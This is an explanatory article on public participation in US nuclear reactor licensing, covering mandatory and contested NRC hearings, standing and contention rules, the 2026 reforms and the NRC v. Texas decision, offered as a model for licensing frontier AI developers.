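# Public hearings in nuclear reactor licensing as a model for licensing AI developers

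## What is a public hearing in reactor licensing?

In the United States, a company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial nuclear reactor. People whom the reactor could harm have a legal right to contest that license before a panel of judges. Legislators have begun to propose licenses for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide what part, if any, the public should have in licensing. Nuclear regulators have dealt with that question for about seventy years, and the US approach changed a good deal during 2026.

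### Where the right comes from

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies. Section 189a of the act requires the agency to hold a hearing when "any person whose interest may be affected" by a license asks for one. In 1957 Congress also required hearings on certain applications even when nobody asked. Lawyers call these mandatory, or uncontested, hearings. Congress appears to have ended them in December 2026, but for most of the history of American nuclear power every new reactor went through one.

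The 1957 amendment came out of a dispute about secrecy. At the time, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1956 it issued a construction permit for the Fermi fast breeder reactor near Detroit, although its safety advisers had doubts about the evidence, and it withheld their report from the public. The NRC, in its *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), traced the amendment largely to the AEC's double role and to concern in Congress that outsiders could not see how the agency reached its decisions. The hearing was meant to be an open forum for disclosing and debating the details of a project, according to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023), a Columbia University report that argues for abolishing the hearing.

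Two later laws set up the institutions that exist today. Until 1962, a single hearing examiner presided over AEC cases. Congress then allowed the agency to appoint three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards, with one member qualified to run legal proceedings and two with technical backgrounds, so that the people deciding a dispute about emergency cooling could follow the engineering. The same law ended automatic hearings for operating licenses but kept them for construction permits. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 then abolished the AEC. The NRC took over regulation in 1975, and a separate agency, whose work the Department of Energy now does, took over the promotion of nuclear power.

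The NRC interpreted the mandatory hearing requirement as applying to construction permits, early site permits (which approve a location before construction) and combined licenses (which cover both construction and operation).

### Who does what

The applicant is usually a utility or a company that designs reactors. Engineers, scientists and environmental specialists on the NRC staff question the applicant about its application, often for many months, and then write a safety evaluation and an environmental review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts from outside the staff, reviews the safety case separately and publishes its advice.

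The Commission itself sits above the staff and has five seats. The President appoints its members and the Senate confirms them. When somebody contests a license, a licensing board hears the dispute, and the losing side can ask the Commission to review the result. A challenger the board has admitted as a party is called an intervenor, and may be a resident, an environmental group, a county, a state or a tribe.

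In a contested case, the staff take a position of their own rather than advise the judges. They have usually spent a long time getting the application into a form they can accept, so the intervenor often has to argue against both the applicant and the regulator's own experts.

### Comment, mandatory hearing, contested hearing

People use "public hearing" for procedures that have little in common. Suppose a farmer downstream of a proposed reactor thinks the applicant has underestimated the worst flood the river could produce.

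Anyone, including the farmer, can send in a public comment, for instance on the draft environmental review. The staff should consider the comment, but no judge rules on it, and sending it does not make the farmer a party to the case.

Or the farmer can petition for a contested hearing. That takes standing, which is a showing that the license could harm the farmer's own interests, and at least one contention, a specific and supported claim that the application or the review of it is deficient. If the board accepts both, the flood estimate becomes an issue that judges have to decide on evidence, and the farmer can appeal if they decide it badly. (The NRC finalized faster schedules for these cases on October 30, 2026, as Newsroom America reported in *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).)

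The mandatory hearing went ahead whatever the farmer did. Until June 2026, the farmer could not take part in it beyond reading the documents that the NRC made public. Congress had created the procedure for the sake of openness, but it had come to involve only the applicant, the staff and the commissioners.

### What the Commission did when nobody objected

The mandatory hearing came last, as Norman and Burns (2024) describe in *The NRC Needs Congress to Cut the Red Tape on Licensing Hearings*, a piece for the think tank Third Way. The staff first finished the safety and environmental reviews, and any contested issues went through their own hearing. For the mandatory hearing, the staff and the applicant filed written submissions, gave oral presentations and presented panels of witnesses for questioning. Both could file further submissions afterwards, and the Commission then issued a decision.

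The commissioners carried out what the agency called a sufficiency review, in which they judged whether the staff's work was adequate to support the license without redoing the engineering themselves. In a 2005 decision on a site permit at Clinton, Illinois, the Commission wrote that the staff had "prime responsibility for technical fact-finding on uncontested matters." This format was a policy choice, as the NRC now stresses. No statute required it, and the Act does not define "hearing" or specify what a mandatory one should contain.

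The rules were more specific about environmental questions because of a lawsuit. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court held that the AEC could not leave environmental issues out of mandatory hearings that dealt with safety. The AEC responded in 1972 by adding a list of required findings to its rules. Whoever presided had to determine whether the agency had complied with the National Environmental Policy Act, strike an independent balance among the conflicting factors, weigh costs, benefits and alternatives, and judge whether the staff's environmental review was adequate. In 2007 the NRC deleted its list of required findings from one part of its rules but overlooked a matching environmental list in another, so for almost two decades the rules specified the environmental findings the presiding officer had to make but not the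 safety findings.

Over twenty years, the Commission also delegated the job of presiding in some cases and then took it back. It eventually moved to a hearing on paper, which consists only of written submissions from the applicant and the staff.

### The case that it had become a formality

Most critics of the mandatory hearing wanted more reactors, but several had run the process themselves. Burns, who co-wrote both the Columbia report and the Third Way piece, is a former NRC chairman. An NRC task force recommended in 2007 that the agency ask Congress to abolish the requirement.

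Critics complained first about the staff time that hearings take. *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a Breakthrough Institute paper, collects the agency's figures for staff hours and converts them to dollars at the agency's 2024 rate of $321 an hour. The row below for Hermes, a demonstration reactor that Kairos Power is building in Tennessee, uses the same rate.

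| Type of application | Staff hours for the mandatory hearing | Cost at $321 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit for Hermes (estimate, 2023) | about 1,500 | $481,500 |
| Early site permits (three cases, 2007 report) | about 2,000 to 3,000 each | $642,000 to $963,000 |
| Combined licenses (NRC projection) | 6,000 to 6,750 | about $2 million |

The whole Hermes review was expected to take 18,000 hours, so the hearing added about 8 percent. The Hermes and combined-license figures are forecasts, and none of the three figures includes time spent by the applicant's own lawyers and engineers. A witness before a House subcommittee in 2026 said the applicants' costs were in the millions of dollars, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Energy subcommittee discusses nuclear reform bills, draft legislation*. These sums are small compared with the price of a power reactor.

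Delay mattered more. The hearing started only after the staff had finished its review, so every week of it pushed back the license. Norman and Burns put the delay at four months for Hermes, and cite an Idaho National Laboratory study that found licensing could finish four to seven months earlier without the hearing requirement. But these figures reflect the hearing format the NRC had chosen at the time as much as they reflect the statute. In April 2024 the NRC's General Counsel gave the commissioners five ways to run the hearing within the existing law, and estimated that the quickest could allow a decision two months after the staff review ended. One of the five was the paper hearing the Commission later adopted.

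The hearing's results did more to damage its reputation. The Breakthrough Institute reports that these hearings had not produced findings different from the staff's. In July 2023, Dan Dorman, who had been the NRC's most senior staff member, was asked in Congress whether a formal mandatory hearing was necessary for safety when nobody contested the license. He answered, "I don't believe it is." Bowen and colleagues call the commissioners' contribution at that stage negligible, especially for later copies of a design the agency has already examined. They add that the original reasons for the hearing no longer apply, because the industry is no longer experimental, the regulator no longer promotes nuclear power, and anyone can read applications and staff evaluations online.

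### The case for keeping it

Few people have defended the mandatory hearing in recent years, and much of the case for it has to come from Congress's reasons for requiring it in 1957.

One argument for requiring a hearing on every application is that an uncontested application may still be flawed. Contesting a license takes money, experts and a lawyer, and the people near a remote site may have none of these. The mandatory hearing guaranteed that somebody other than the staff who wrote the review would question it in every case before construction began. The finding that no hearing changed the outcome is weaker evidence against this argument than it seems, because staff who know that five commissioners will question them in public may do more careful work beforehand, and a count of reversed decisions would miss that. The hearings may also have had no such effect. Nobody has compared reviews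 with and without a hearing at the end, and it is hard to see how anyone could have while the law required one every time.

Defenders of repeal can answer that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards already gives a second opinion in public. That is a good answer as long as the committee keeps reviewing every important application. In November 2026 the House passed a separate bill that would let the advisory committee decline to review issues that do not merit its attention, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. This is probably harmless for a repeat of a known design. But people have justified repeal by pointing to the advisory committee's review, and Congress has been considering whether to loosen that review too.

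The argument about the AEC's double role has also come back in a different form. Repeal makes sense if the NRC is independent, but in 2026 Democrats in Congress doubted that it still was. *House Panel Approves Roster Of Nuclear Energy Bills* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles nuclear bills, threatened to hold up the whole package because the Trump administration had fired a Democratic NRC commissioner and subjected the agency's decisions to White House review. The NRC now describes its job as including "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society" (NRC, 2026). These changes don't recreate the AEC, which ran its own development program, but they weaken the claim that the worries of 1957 are purely historical.

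But it's not clear that the old hearing would have done much to protect the agency from political pressure. The commissioners presided over it, so it would have been a poor defense if they were under pressure themselves. A hearing in which outsiders can ask questions would better protect the agency's independence.

### The rule and policy of 2026

The NRC redesigned the mandatory hearing in two steps, acting under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which set deadlines for some license reviews, and Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, in which President Trump told the agency to streamline its hearings.

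The first step was the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule published on April 15 and effective May 15. It removed the requirement for environmental findings that dated from *Calvert Cliffs*. The NRC reasoned that the court had required findings on environmental issues at a hearing only if safety issues needed them too, and the rules had required none for safety since 2007. The rule also removed the wording that made a hearing a step toward issuing a site permit or combined license, and it clarified that the procedures for legal disputes do not apply to mandatory hearings. The NRC expected the changes to save time but gave no figures, citing a lack of reliable data.

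After that, a mandatory hearing had almost no required content. The NRC redefined it in a policy statement that took effect on June 8. The hearing now takes place at the start of the review, roughly 30 days after the agency formally accepts a complete application. The commissioners have delegated the job of presiding to the staff's executive director, and a trained facilitator runs the meeting with at least one senior official in the room.

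A public hearing in reactor licensing is modeled on the kind a town council holds on a planning question. It takes place as near the site as practicable and generally away from the applicant's premises. Presentations typically last an hour at most, with no more than 30 minutes for the applicant. The public then has up to three hours to speak, with five minutes for each speaker. Staff answer what questions they can during the hearing, publish a summary that answers the rest, and accept written comments for another two weeks. The policy applied immediately to applications already under review.

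The change helped the public by letting people speak while the staff were still deciding what to investigate. Under the old format, they could only read the file near the end, without commenting. The NRC points out that the 1957 congressional study behind the original amendment called for a chance to give views early without the burden of a contested case. But at this early stage people can criticize only the application, because the staff have not yet written their evaluation. No decisions are made at the meeting. The staff are to take comments into account "as appropriate," but nobody rules on them, and no one outside the staff checks the finished review as the commissioners used to. In substance, the mandatory hearing had become a well-organized public comment session. The right to request a contested hearing did not change.

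### Congress steps in

The new format may not last long. On November 9, 2026, the House passed H.R. 5549, the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act, which would remove the duty to hold a hearing that nobody has requested. Versions of the bipartisan bill had been before Congress for several years. According to *Congress Finds Its Fast Lane for Nuclear Legislation* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), the NRC would generally give 30 days' notice of an application and could then issue the license without a hearing unless an affected person requested one. Any hearings would follow informal procedures, and the changes would also apply to pending cases.

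By then senators had put the measure into a much larger permitting bill, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), where section 1501 is titled "Updating Hearing Procedures." On November 8, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* identified that section as the hearings bill. The Senate passed the larger bill 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). President Trump signed it on December 3.

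If section 1501 follows the House bill, as the Alliance's description suggests, it ends the mandatory hearing after 69 years. The timing is slightly odd, because the main complaint was delay at the end of the review, and the June policy had already dealt with that by moving the hearing to the beginning. Under that policy alone, a later Commission could have brought the old format back. Repeal makes the change permanent and saves some staff time, but it also removes the guarantee of a public meeting. The NRC can still hold one near each proposed site, but section 189a would no longer require it to. A month before the signing, Finan (2026) argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that reforms of this kind will last only if the agency preserves safety oversight and public confidence when carrying them out.

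The older half of section 189a remains in force. The House committee said its bill did not change affected people's right to request a hearing on specific matters. But there will now be a hearing only if an affected person, such as a farmer downstream, notices the application in time, requests a hearing and persuades the agency to grant it.

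## Who may intervene, and what must they show?

A farmer who wants a contested hearing needs both standing and an admissible contention. In *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*, the NRC traces both requirements to section 189a. It bases standing on the section's reference to an affected interest, and it reads the word "request" as allowing it to require a proper account of what is wrong with the application. A federal appeals court accepted this reading of "request" in 1974, when it held that living near a plant and objecting to it did not by itself entitle anyone to a hearing.

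Petitioners also have to act quickly. Under the hearing rule that took effect on December 3, 2026, they have 60 days from the notice in the most complex cases, such as a new reactor that does not use an approved design. They have 45 days for most license renewals and 30 days for some smaller changes, according to Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an investment newsletter. PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut* reports that in March the NRC had proposed 30 days for nearly everything. Thirty days is very little time to read an application that may run to thousands of pages and find an expert willing to criticize it.

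### Standing

The Atomic Energy Act does not define an affected interest, and the constitutional limits on who can sue in federal court do not bind the NRC. In 1976, in a case about the proposed Pebble Springs plant in Oregon, the Commission adopted the courts' tests anyway. It thought its hearings would benefit if the people contesting a license had something concrete to lose.

A petitioner must show a concrete injury that is already happening or imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to the license (causation), and a decision in the petitioner's favor must be one that would probably prevent or reduce it (redressability). The injury must also be of a kind that the relevant law protects people against, which in NRC cases mostly means harm to health, safety, property or the environment. The farmer's injury would be contaminated land after a flood disabled the reactor's safety equipment.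 The license would cause it by allowing the reactor to run, and the board could redress it by refusing the license or requiring better flood protection. An electricity customer worried about higher bills would not qualify, and neither would a professor with a purely academic interest in reactor safety.

The farmer may not have to argue any of this. The NRC presumes that people who live or often spend time within about 50 miles of a power reactor have standing to contest its construction permit, operating license, combined license, license renewal and some license amendments. In other cases the petitioner has to make the full argument, and even a close neighbor can lose if the license change is too minor to affect anyone off the site.

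Applicants challenged the presumption in 2009, in cases about new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and Fermi in Michigan. They argued that courts require an actual or imminent injury, and that a serious accident is so improbable that any injury from one is hypothetical. The Commission replied that people within 50 miles would face a realistic threat of harm if a release occurred, and that the presumption was only a shortcut to the result the courts' tests would give. This reply is not fully convincing, because the applicants were disputing how likely a release was.

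The licensing board in the Calvert Cliffs case had a better answer. At the time someone files a petition, the only estimate of the accident risk is usually the applicant's own. If petitioners had to show that the risk exceeded some threshold before they could get in, they would have to accept or refute the very analysis they wanted a hearing to test. The board added that the Act, and not the case law on federal courts, decides who can have an NRC hearing, so the agency could keep the presumption even if a court would be stricter. (The shortcut depends on a reactor accident having a location, which the harms people fear from an AI model often lack.)

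A petitioner who has standing can raise arguments that go beyond their own injury. In a 2009 case about a uranium mine in Nebraska, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held that someone with standing can press any admissible contention that could lead to the outcome that would protect them. A farmer with standing to oppose a reactor could therefore challenge its earthquake analysis as well as its flood estimate, because a successful challenge to either might stop the license.

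Most intervenors are groups, and a group usually gets standing through its members. It has to identify at least one member who would have standing individually and has authorized the group to represent them. The case must also relate to the group's purpose and not require the member to take part personally. A national environmental organization with one willing member 20 miles from the site can generally meet these conditions. An equally expert organization with no members nearby has a much harder time, because a general interest in nuclear safety does not count as an injury.

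States, local governments and tribes can establish standing more easily. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions*, in the version in force before 2012, excused a state, a locality or an affected federally recognized tribe from showing standing if the facility was within its boundaries. The NRC kept that exemption when it revised the rule in 2012. A neighboring county must still show an interest of its own. Every government that wants to be a full party needs an admissible contention, as private petitioners do. A government without one can still ask to participate in a hearing that someone else has obtained.

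### Letting in people without standing

The Commission also created an exception at Pebble Springs, called discretionary intervention. A board could admit a petitioner who lacked standing but had something useful to contribute. It was to weigh three considerations in favor:

- how far the petitioner would help develop a sound record,
- what interest the petitioner had in the case, and
- how the decision might affect that interest.

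The case for admission was weaker if the petitioner could protect the interest in another way, if an existing party already represented it, or if the petitioner would broaden or delay the case. The exception could help an engineer who lives 500 miles away but knows more than anyone else about a particular valve.

James Tourtellotte, a senior NRC hearing lawyer, complained in 1981 that boards used this power too freely and did not explain why. A task force he chaired recommended abolishing it. The Commission, which called the procedure extraordinary, kept it and wrote it into the rules in 2004. But the rules made it much less important by letting a board consider discretionary intervention only if another petitioner already has standing and an admissible contention. The distant engineer can therefore join a hearing only when someone else has triggered it.

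It is not clear whether discretionary intervention, the exception for people without standing, survived the hearing rule of November 2026. Gayed reports that the rule does not change who has standing, but it could have removed the exception without changing that. Newsroom America's report on the NRC's announcement does not mention the exception. After 2004, discretionary intervention could not start a hearing on its own, so its loss would matter mainly to outside experts and national groups.

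### The six tests for a contention

Standing is usually the easier requirement for people who live nearby. The contention rule, 10 CFR 2.309(f)(1), is much harder. For each contention, the petitioner has to:

1. state the specific issue of law or fact in dispute;
2. briefly explain the basis for raising it;
3. show that it falls within the scope of this proceeding;
4. show that it is material, meaning that it bears on a finding the NRC must make before it can grant the license;
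5. give the facts or expert opinions that support the claim, with references to the sources the petitioner will rely on;
6. show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by identifying the parts of the application that are wrong and explaining why, or by identifying something the law requires that the application leaves out.

A farmer's petition that said only that the reactor could flood would fail. A stronger petition would cite the page of the application that gives the highest expected water level, point out that the calculation omits two recent floods, and attach a hydrologist's statement that water could reach the emergency generators. It would also have to connect this evidence to the NRC's requirement that safety equipment withstand natural hazards. The farmer has to prepare all of this before having any right to documents from the other side, and has to pay the hydrologist.

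At this stage, boards have to decide whether the hydrologist has given reasons, but they are not supposed to decide whether the hydrologist is right. Both the applicant and the NRC staff can file answers arguing that the reasons are inadequate. Judging whether an expert opinion has enough support to deserve a hearing is hard to separate from judging whether it is correct. The rule works best against unsupported contentions. It is more troubling when a petitioner has half of a good argument and would need the applicant's internal calculations to complete it.

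The last test is easier to meet when the application lacks an analysis the law requires, because the petitioner need not show what the analysis would have found. But the applicant can then supply the analysis, which makes the contention moot, and the petitioner has to file a new one challenging the analysis itself. A petitioner can therefore improve an application without getting to a hearing.

Gayed reports that the November 2026 rule did not raise the standard for admitting a contention. In March, the NRC had proposed requiring petitioners to put more of their evidence in the first filing, but it dropped that requirement after receiving 33 comment submissions. It also dropped a plan to rule on standing and contentions in separate rounds, which the law firm Pillsbury had described as an attempt to save effort. People can still represent themselves.

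### Why the NRC tightened the rule in 1989

For most of the 1970s and 1980s, a petitioner only had to state the basis for each contention "with reasonable specificity." Boards could not ask whether any evidence supported it, and they were even more lenient with petitioners who had no lawyer. Petitioners could meet the standard by copying contentions from a case about another reactor. Some then had no evidence of their own and tried to build a case by cross-examining the applicant's witnesses.

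The Shearon Harris case in North Carolina became the standard example of the old rule's problems. Petitioners proposed about 500 contentions, the board admitted 60 for discovery, and the parties litigated about 10 after two years of negotiation. These numbers make the old rule look bad, but they can also be read as showing that the board eliminated nearly all the weak contentions and lacked a quick way to do it. This is also one extreme case, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

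Pressure for change grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which gave intervenors many new issues to raise. By 1981 the Commission feared that expensive new reactors would sit idle until the hearings on their operating licenses ended, and members of Congress were complaining. The Commission first told boards to manage cases more firmly. It added that a party with less money or time still had to meet the same obligations, so stricter management would be hardest on local volunteers.

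The people who ran the hearings disagreed about the remedy. Tourtellotte and the NRC staff wanted petitioners to produce supporting facts or expert opinion at the start and to show a genuine dispute with the applicant. B. Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the licensing board panel, preferred to leave the threshold alone and give judges more power to dismiss meritless contentions. He also thought the NRC was asking for contentions too early. Petitioners had to file soon after the application arrived, before the staff had written their safety evaluation, and many of the arguments over admissibility came from that incomplete record. Cotter suggested setting the filing deadline no earlier than 60 days before the staff published that evaluation.

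Cotter's diagnosis seems at least as plausible as Tourtellotte's. A petitioner who has read the staff's evaluation can write more precise contentions and drop those the staff have already dealt with. But later filing would have pushed the hearing toward the end of the review, when delay is most expensive. The lawyers who faced intervenors in hearings favored a higher threshold, but several of the judges who decided between them did not.

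The Commission chose the higher threshold and adopted the final rule in August 1989, after first asking for public comment on the idea in 1981. The rule added the requirements for supporting facts or opinions and for a genuine dispute, now the fifth and sixth tests. The Commission said it wanted to stop intervenors from using hearings as a "fishing expedition."

### The answer from the D.C. Circuit

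The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, challenged the rule in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. The group had reason to hope it would win, because the same court had ruled in its favor in 1984 in a case about emergency drills. The NRC considered the results of those drills when it decided whether to license a plant but had excluded them from hearings. The court held that the agency could not exclude an issue from the hearing if it was material to the licensing decision.

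The group argued that the 1989 rule would have much the same effect, because people who could not support material issues in time would lose their chance to raise them, especially when the relevant facts were in staff documents not yet written. The court upheld the rule in 1990. The Act gave people a right to a hearing but specified very little about how to request one. The court found nothing in it that prevented the NRC from requiring some factual support first, since petitioners who had to explain a claim before the hearing still had the right to make it.

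But the group had challenged the rule as written, before anyone could show how boards would use it. The court left open a later challenge if the NRC applied the rule in a way that completely excluded a material issue. The court's answer therefore depended a good deal on what happens to contentions that petitioners could not have written by the first deadline.

A petitioner who files late has to show good cause. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the March proposal, summarizes the test: the contention must rest on new and materially different information, and the petitioner must file promptly once that information is available. The farmer can file a new contention about water use, for example, if the staff's environmental review contains a much higher estimate than the application did, but not if the review repeats the application's number. Before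 2012 boards weighed eight factors, including the petitioner's interest and the delay the contention might cause. Under the current test, which is simpler, petitioners have a harder time raising a serious problem they missed in the original documents.

Under the March proposal, a petitioner who filed a new contention after a set date near the end of the proceeding would also have had to meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record, so that only critical issues got through. The NRC reasoned that parties can otherwise delay a license by filing new contentions that late. It acknowledged that parties often file new contentions because applicants have changed their applications.

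### Issues that a rule has already settled

Some contentions fail however good the evidence is, because 10 CFR 2.335 bars anyone from challenging an NRC regulation in a licensing hearing. If a reactor meets the NRC's limit on radiation doses, an intervenor can't argue that the limit should be lower. Anyone who wants a lower limit can ask the agency to change the regulation for every plant.

There is a good case for this, because without it each licensing board could set its own safety standard, and parties would argue about the same general question at every site. The Supreme Court accepted the same reasoning for environmental questions in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), which allowed the NRC to evaluate the effects of the nuclear fuel cycle once and use the result in every license. Problems arise when the general analysis becomes outdated or doesn't fit a particular plant.

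The license renewal for Limerick, a plant near Philadelphia, shows how this works for severe accidents. Applicants for renewal generally have to study what changes to the plant might reduce the harm from such an accident. An NRC regulation excuses them if the staff have already considered the question for that plant, as they had for Limerick in 1989. In 2011, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the 1989 study was out of date and that there was significant new information.

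The licensing board admitted part of the contention, but the Commission reversed. The regulation exempted Limerick from another study, so a complaint that the existing study was too old was in effect a challenge to the regulation. The group could ask for a waiver, but only on the basis of special circumstances, which under the Commission's case law must be particular to the plant and not common to a large class of plants. The Commission denied the waiver and sent the group's information to the staff to consider as a comment on the environmental review. The D.C. Circuit upheld the result in 2016.

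So the group's evidence reached the agency, but no judge heard it. The waiver test also has the uncomfortable consequence that a flaw affecting thirty plants has to go through rulemaking, where the agency has much more control over when and whether to act, even though a flaw affecting only one plant might get a hearing. Rulemaking may be the efficient way to deal with a general problem, but it works only if the NRC revisits its general analyses when the evidence changes.

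### Two petitions

In 2007 Eric Epstein, a longtime nuclear activist from the Harrisburg area, asked for a hearing on PPL's plan to raise the power of the two reactors at its Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania by about 13 percent. The board found that Epstein had standing. The NRC's history cites the decision among those that apply the 50-mile presumption to people who live near a reactor or are often in the area. These decisions apply it to certain license amendments as well as new licenses.

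The board then rejected all of Epstein's contentions, and there was no hearing. The Commission upheld that decision later in the year, and the NRC approved the power increase in early 2008. Epstein's concerns included the plant's use of river water. People downstream understandably worry about this, but it is hard to turn into a contention because a separate body, the Susquehanna River Basin Commission, regulates withdrawals from the river. A petitioner has to show that the application is wrong about something the NRC itself must decide, and saying that the plant will take too much water isn't enough.

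In 2008, Progress Energy applied for a combined license to build two reactors in Levy County, Florida. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a national antinuclear group, petitioned to intervene with the Green Party of Florida and the Ecology Party of Florida. In July 2009 the licensing board found that they had standing and admitted parts of three contentions. One was about how pumping water from the site and salt drifting from the cooling towers would affect wetlands and groundwater. The other two were about low-level radioactive waste, which the plant might have to keep on site for a long time because the disposal facility in South Carolina had closed to most states.

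The waste issues dropped out of the case before the hearing. The board heard evidence about water and salt in autumn 2012 and ruled in March 2013 that the staff's environmental review was adequate. The intervenors lost, but by then the staff had published a full environmental impact statement that covered the disputed effects. The NRC issued the license in 2016. Duke Energy, which had taken over Progress, abandoned the project in 2017 for commercial reasons and never built the reactors.

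The Levy petitioners were allowed to intervene because they made specific, technically supported claims about the site's hydrology, on an environmental question that the NRC had to answer before it could issue the license. They were not admitted for being more worried than Epstein or living closer to the site.

Neither case shows how often petitions succeed, but the NRC's forecast for the new rule gives a rough idea. Gayed reports that the agency expects hearing requests in 15 proceedings a year, with a request granted in about 60 percent of them and about a third reaching an evidentiary hearing. That success rate is higher than the six tests might suggest. But a proceeding counts as a success if the board admits one contention from one petitioner, even if it rejects twenty others.

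### What party status buys

Someone who fails to become a party can still send comments to the staff. If there is a hearing, they may also be able to make a short statement at it, known as a limited appearance, but the board does not treat the statement as evidence. A party can see relevant documents, submit testimony, respond to the other side's experts and get a decision with reasons. A party can also appeal to the Commission and then go to court. In 2025 the Supreme Court made it clearer that the right to go to court depends on party status.

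*NRC v. Texas* concerned a license for a private company, Interim Storage Partners, to store spent reactor fuel in west Texas. The state had objected in comments on the draft environmental review but had not tried to intervene. Fasken Land and Minerals, a company with oil and gas interests in the area, had tried to intervene, but the NRC had refused its request. Both then asked the federal appeals court in New Orleans to review the license. In 2023 the court threw out the license, ruling that the NRC had no authority to license private storage away from a reactor.

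The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, without deciding whether the NRC had that authority. The Hobbs Act, which governs court review of NRC licenses, allows only a "party aggrieved" by the agency's order to challenge it. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the parties to a licensing proceeding are the applicant and anyone who has successfully intervened. Texas had only commented, and Fasken's attempt to intervene had failed, so neither could challenge the license. The appeals court had relied on an exception for agencies that act entirely outside their powers, but the majority held that any such exception was very narrow and did not apply.

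Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. They thought Texas and Fasken were parties in the ordinary sense of the word because both had taken part in the proceeding that led to the license, Texas by commenting and Fasken by trying to intervene. In their view, a formal hearing was only one part of that proceeding. They objected especially to letting the NRC's own intervention rules decide who could take the NRC to court. They would also have decided the main question and held the license unlawful.

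The majority's reading fits the Act well, since section 189a requires the agency to admit an affected person "as a party," which implies that no one is a party until admitted. It also gives companies some certainty that a person who skipped the hearing can't undo a license afterward. But the dissent's worry about the agency controlling access to the courts is still serious, and the 1989 rule makes it more so. A person can live next to the site, have an injury that any federal court would recognize, and still be unable to challenge the license because the NRC found that their contention had too little support.

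The majority pointed out that a petitioner who is refused intervention can appeal the refusal. But the court then considers whether the NRC was right to refuse, which is a narrower question than whether the license is lawful. Fasken had appealed its refusal, and the D.C. Circuit had ruled against it in 2023.

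## How does a contested hearing run?

Suppose the farmer downstream has found a hydrologist and is ready to file. The new hearing rule covers only cases that the NRC announces on or after December 3, 2026, so older cases continue on a slower schedule. The longest of the new schedules applies to reactors whose designs the NRC has not yet approved. Under that schedule, the farmer's case would go roughly as follows.

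### From notice to admission

The farmer has 60 days from the NRC's notice of the application to file a petition that covers both standing and contentions. The rules have long allowed the applicant and the NRC staff 25 days to file answers, and the farmer then has 7 days to reply. The reply can only respond to the answers. If the applicant objects that the hydrologist never explained where the extra water would come from, the farmer can't reply with a calculation that could have gone into the petition.

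The licensing board then decides whether to admit the farmer as a party. Gayed reports that boards now have 30 to 35 days after the reply to decide, and can take longer only in "extraordinary circumstances." Boards often admit part of a contention or reword it more narrowly, and the admitted wording limits what the parties can argue. If the board admits only the claim that the flood estimate omits two recent floods, the farmer can't use the hearing to argue that the emergency generators are unreliable.

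A petitioner can appeal immediately only if the board rejected the whole petition, and an applicant can appeal immediately only by arguing that the board should have rejected all of it. A petitioner with one contention admitted and four refused has to wait until the end of the case to appeal the four refusals.

### Documents, testimony and questions

Once the board admits a contention, each party must disclose the documents relevant to it without waiting for a request. Pillsbury's *Comments on Proposed Rule, “Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings”* (2026) point out that this duty is broader than the initial disclosure duty in federal court, where a party need only disclose what it may use to support its own side. The farmer should therefore see the applicant's internal flood calculations, including any that look bad for the applicant. Parties must also update their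 disclosures, which the NRC (2012) changed from every 14 days to once a month.

The 2026 rule reduces the paperwork further. It generally excludes internal text and voice messages, and the staff no longer have to compile a file of documents for the hearing. The staff already publish nearly all of this material in the agency's online library, as the NRC argued in March, but a volunteer who doesn't know the library may have trouble finding the few documents that matter.

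Some contentions never reach a hearing. The parties may settle, or the applicant may ask for summary disposition, a ruling the board can make without a hearing when the parties have no real dispute about the facts. Otherwise, the parties file written expert testimony and then written rebuttals. They also send the judges proposed questions for the other side's witnesses.

At an oral hearing, the judges do most of the questioning. The applicant's engineers typically sit together as a panel, as do the staff's, and the lawyers mostly listen. A party that wants to cross-examine a witness has to persuade the board that an adequate record requires it. The judges can close part of the session to hear confidential evidence. Afterward, each party files the findings it thinks the board should make.

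Under the new rule, boards no longer have to hold an oral hearing by default. Written questions may be enough for a dispute about rainfall records. But a judge who gets an evasive written answer can't follow up immediately, and lawyers have more chance to polish the witness's answers.

### Who has to prove what

The farmer needed evidence to get into the hearing, but once there, the applicant has the burden of proof. It must show that its application meets the NRC's requirements, and the board decides which side's account is more likely to be right. If the evidence on the flood level is evenly balanced, the applicant loses on that point. In disputes about the environmental review, the burden falls mainly on the NRC staff, because the law makes the agency responsible for that review. The applicant usually helps defend it.

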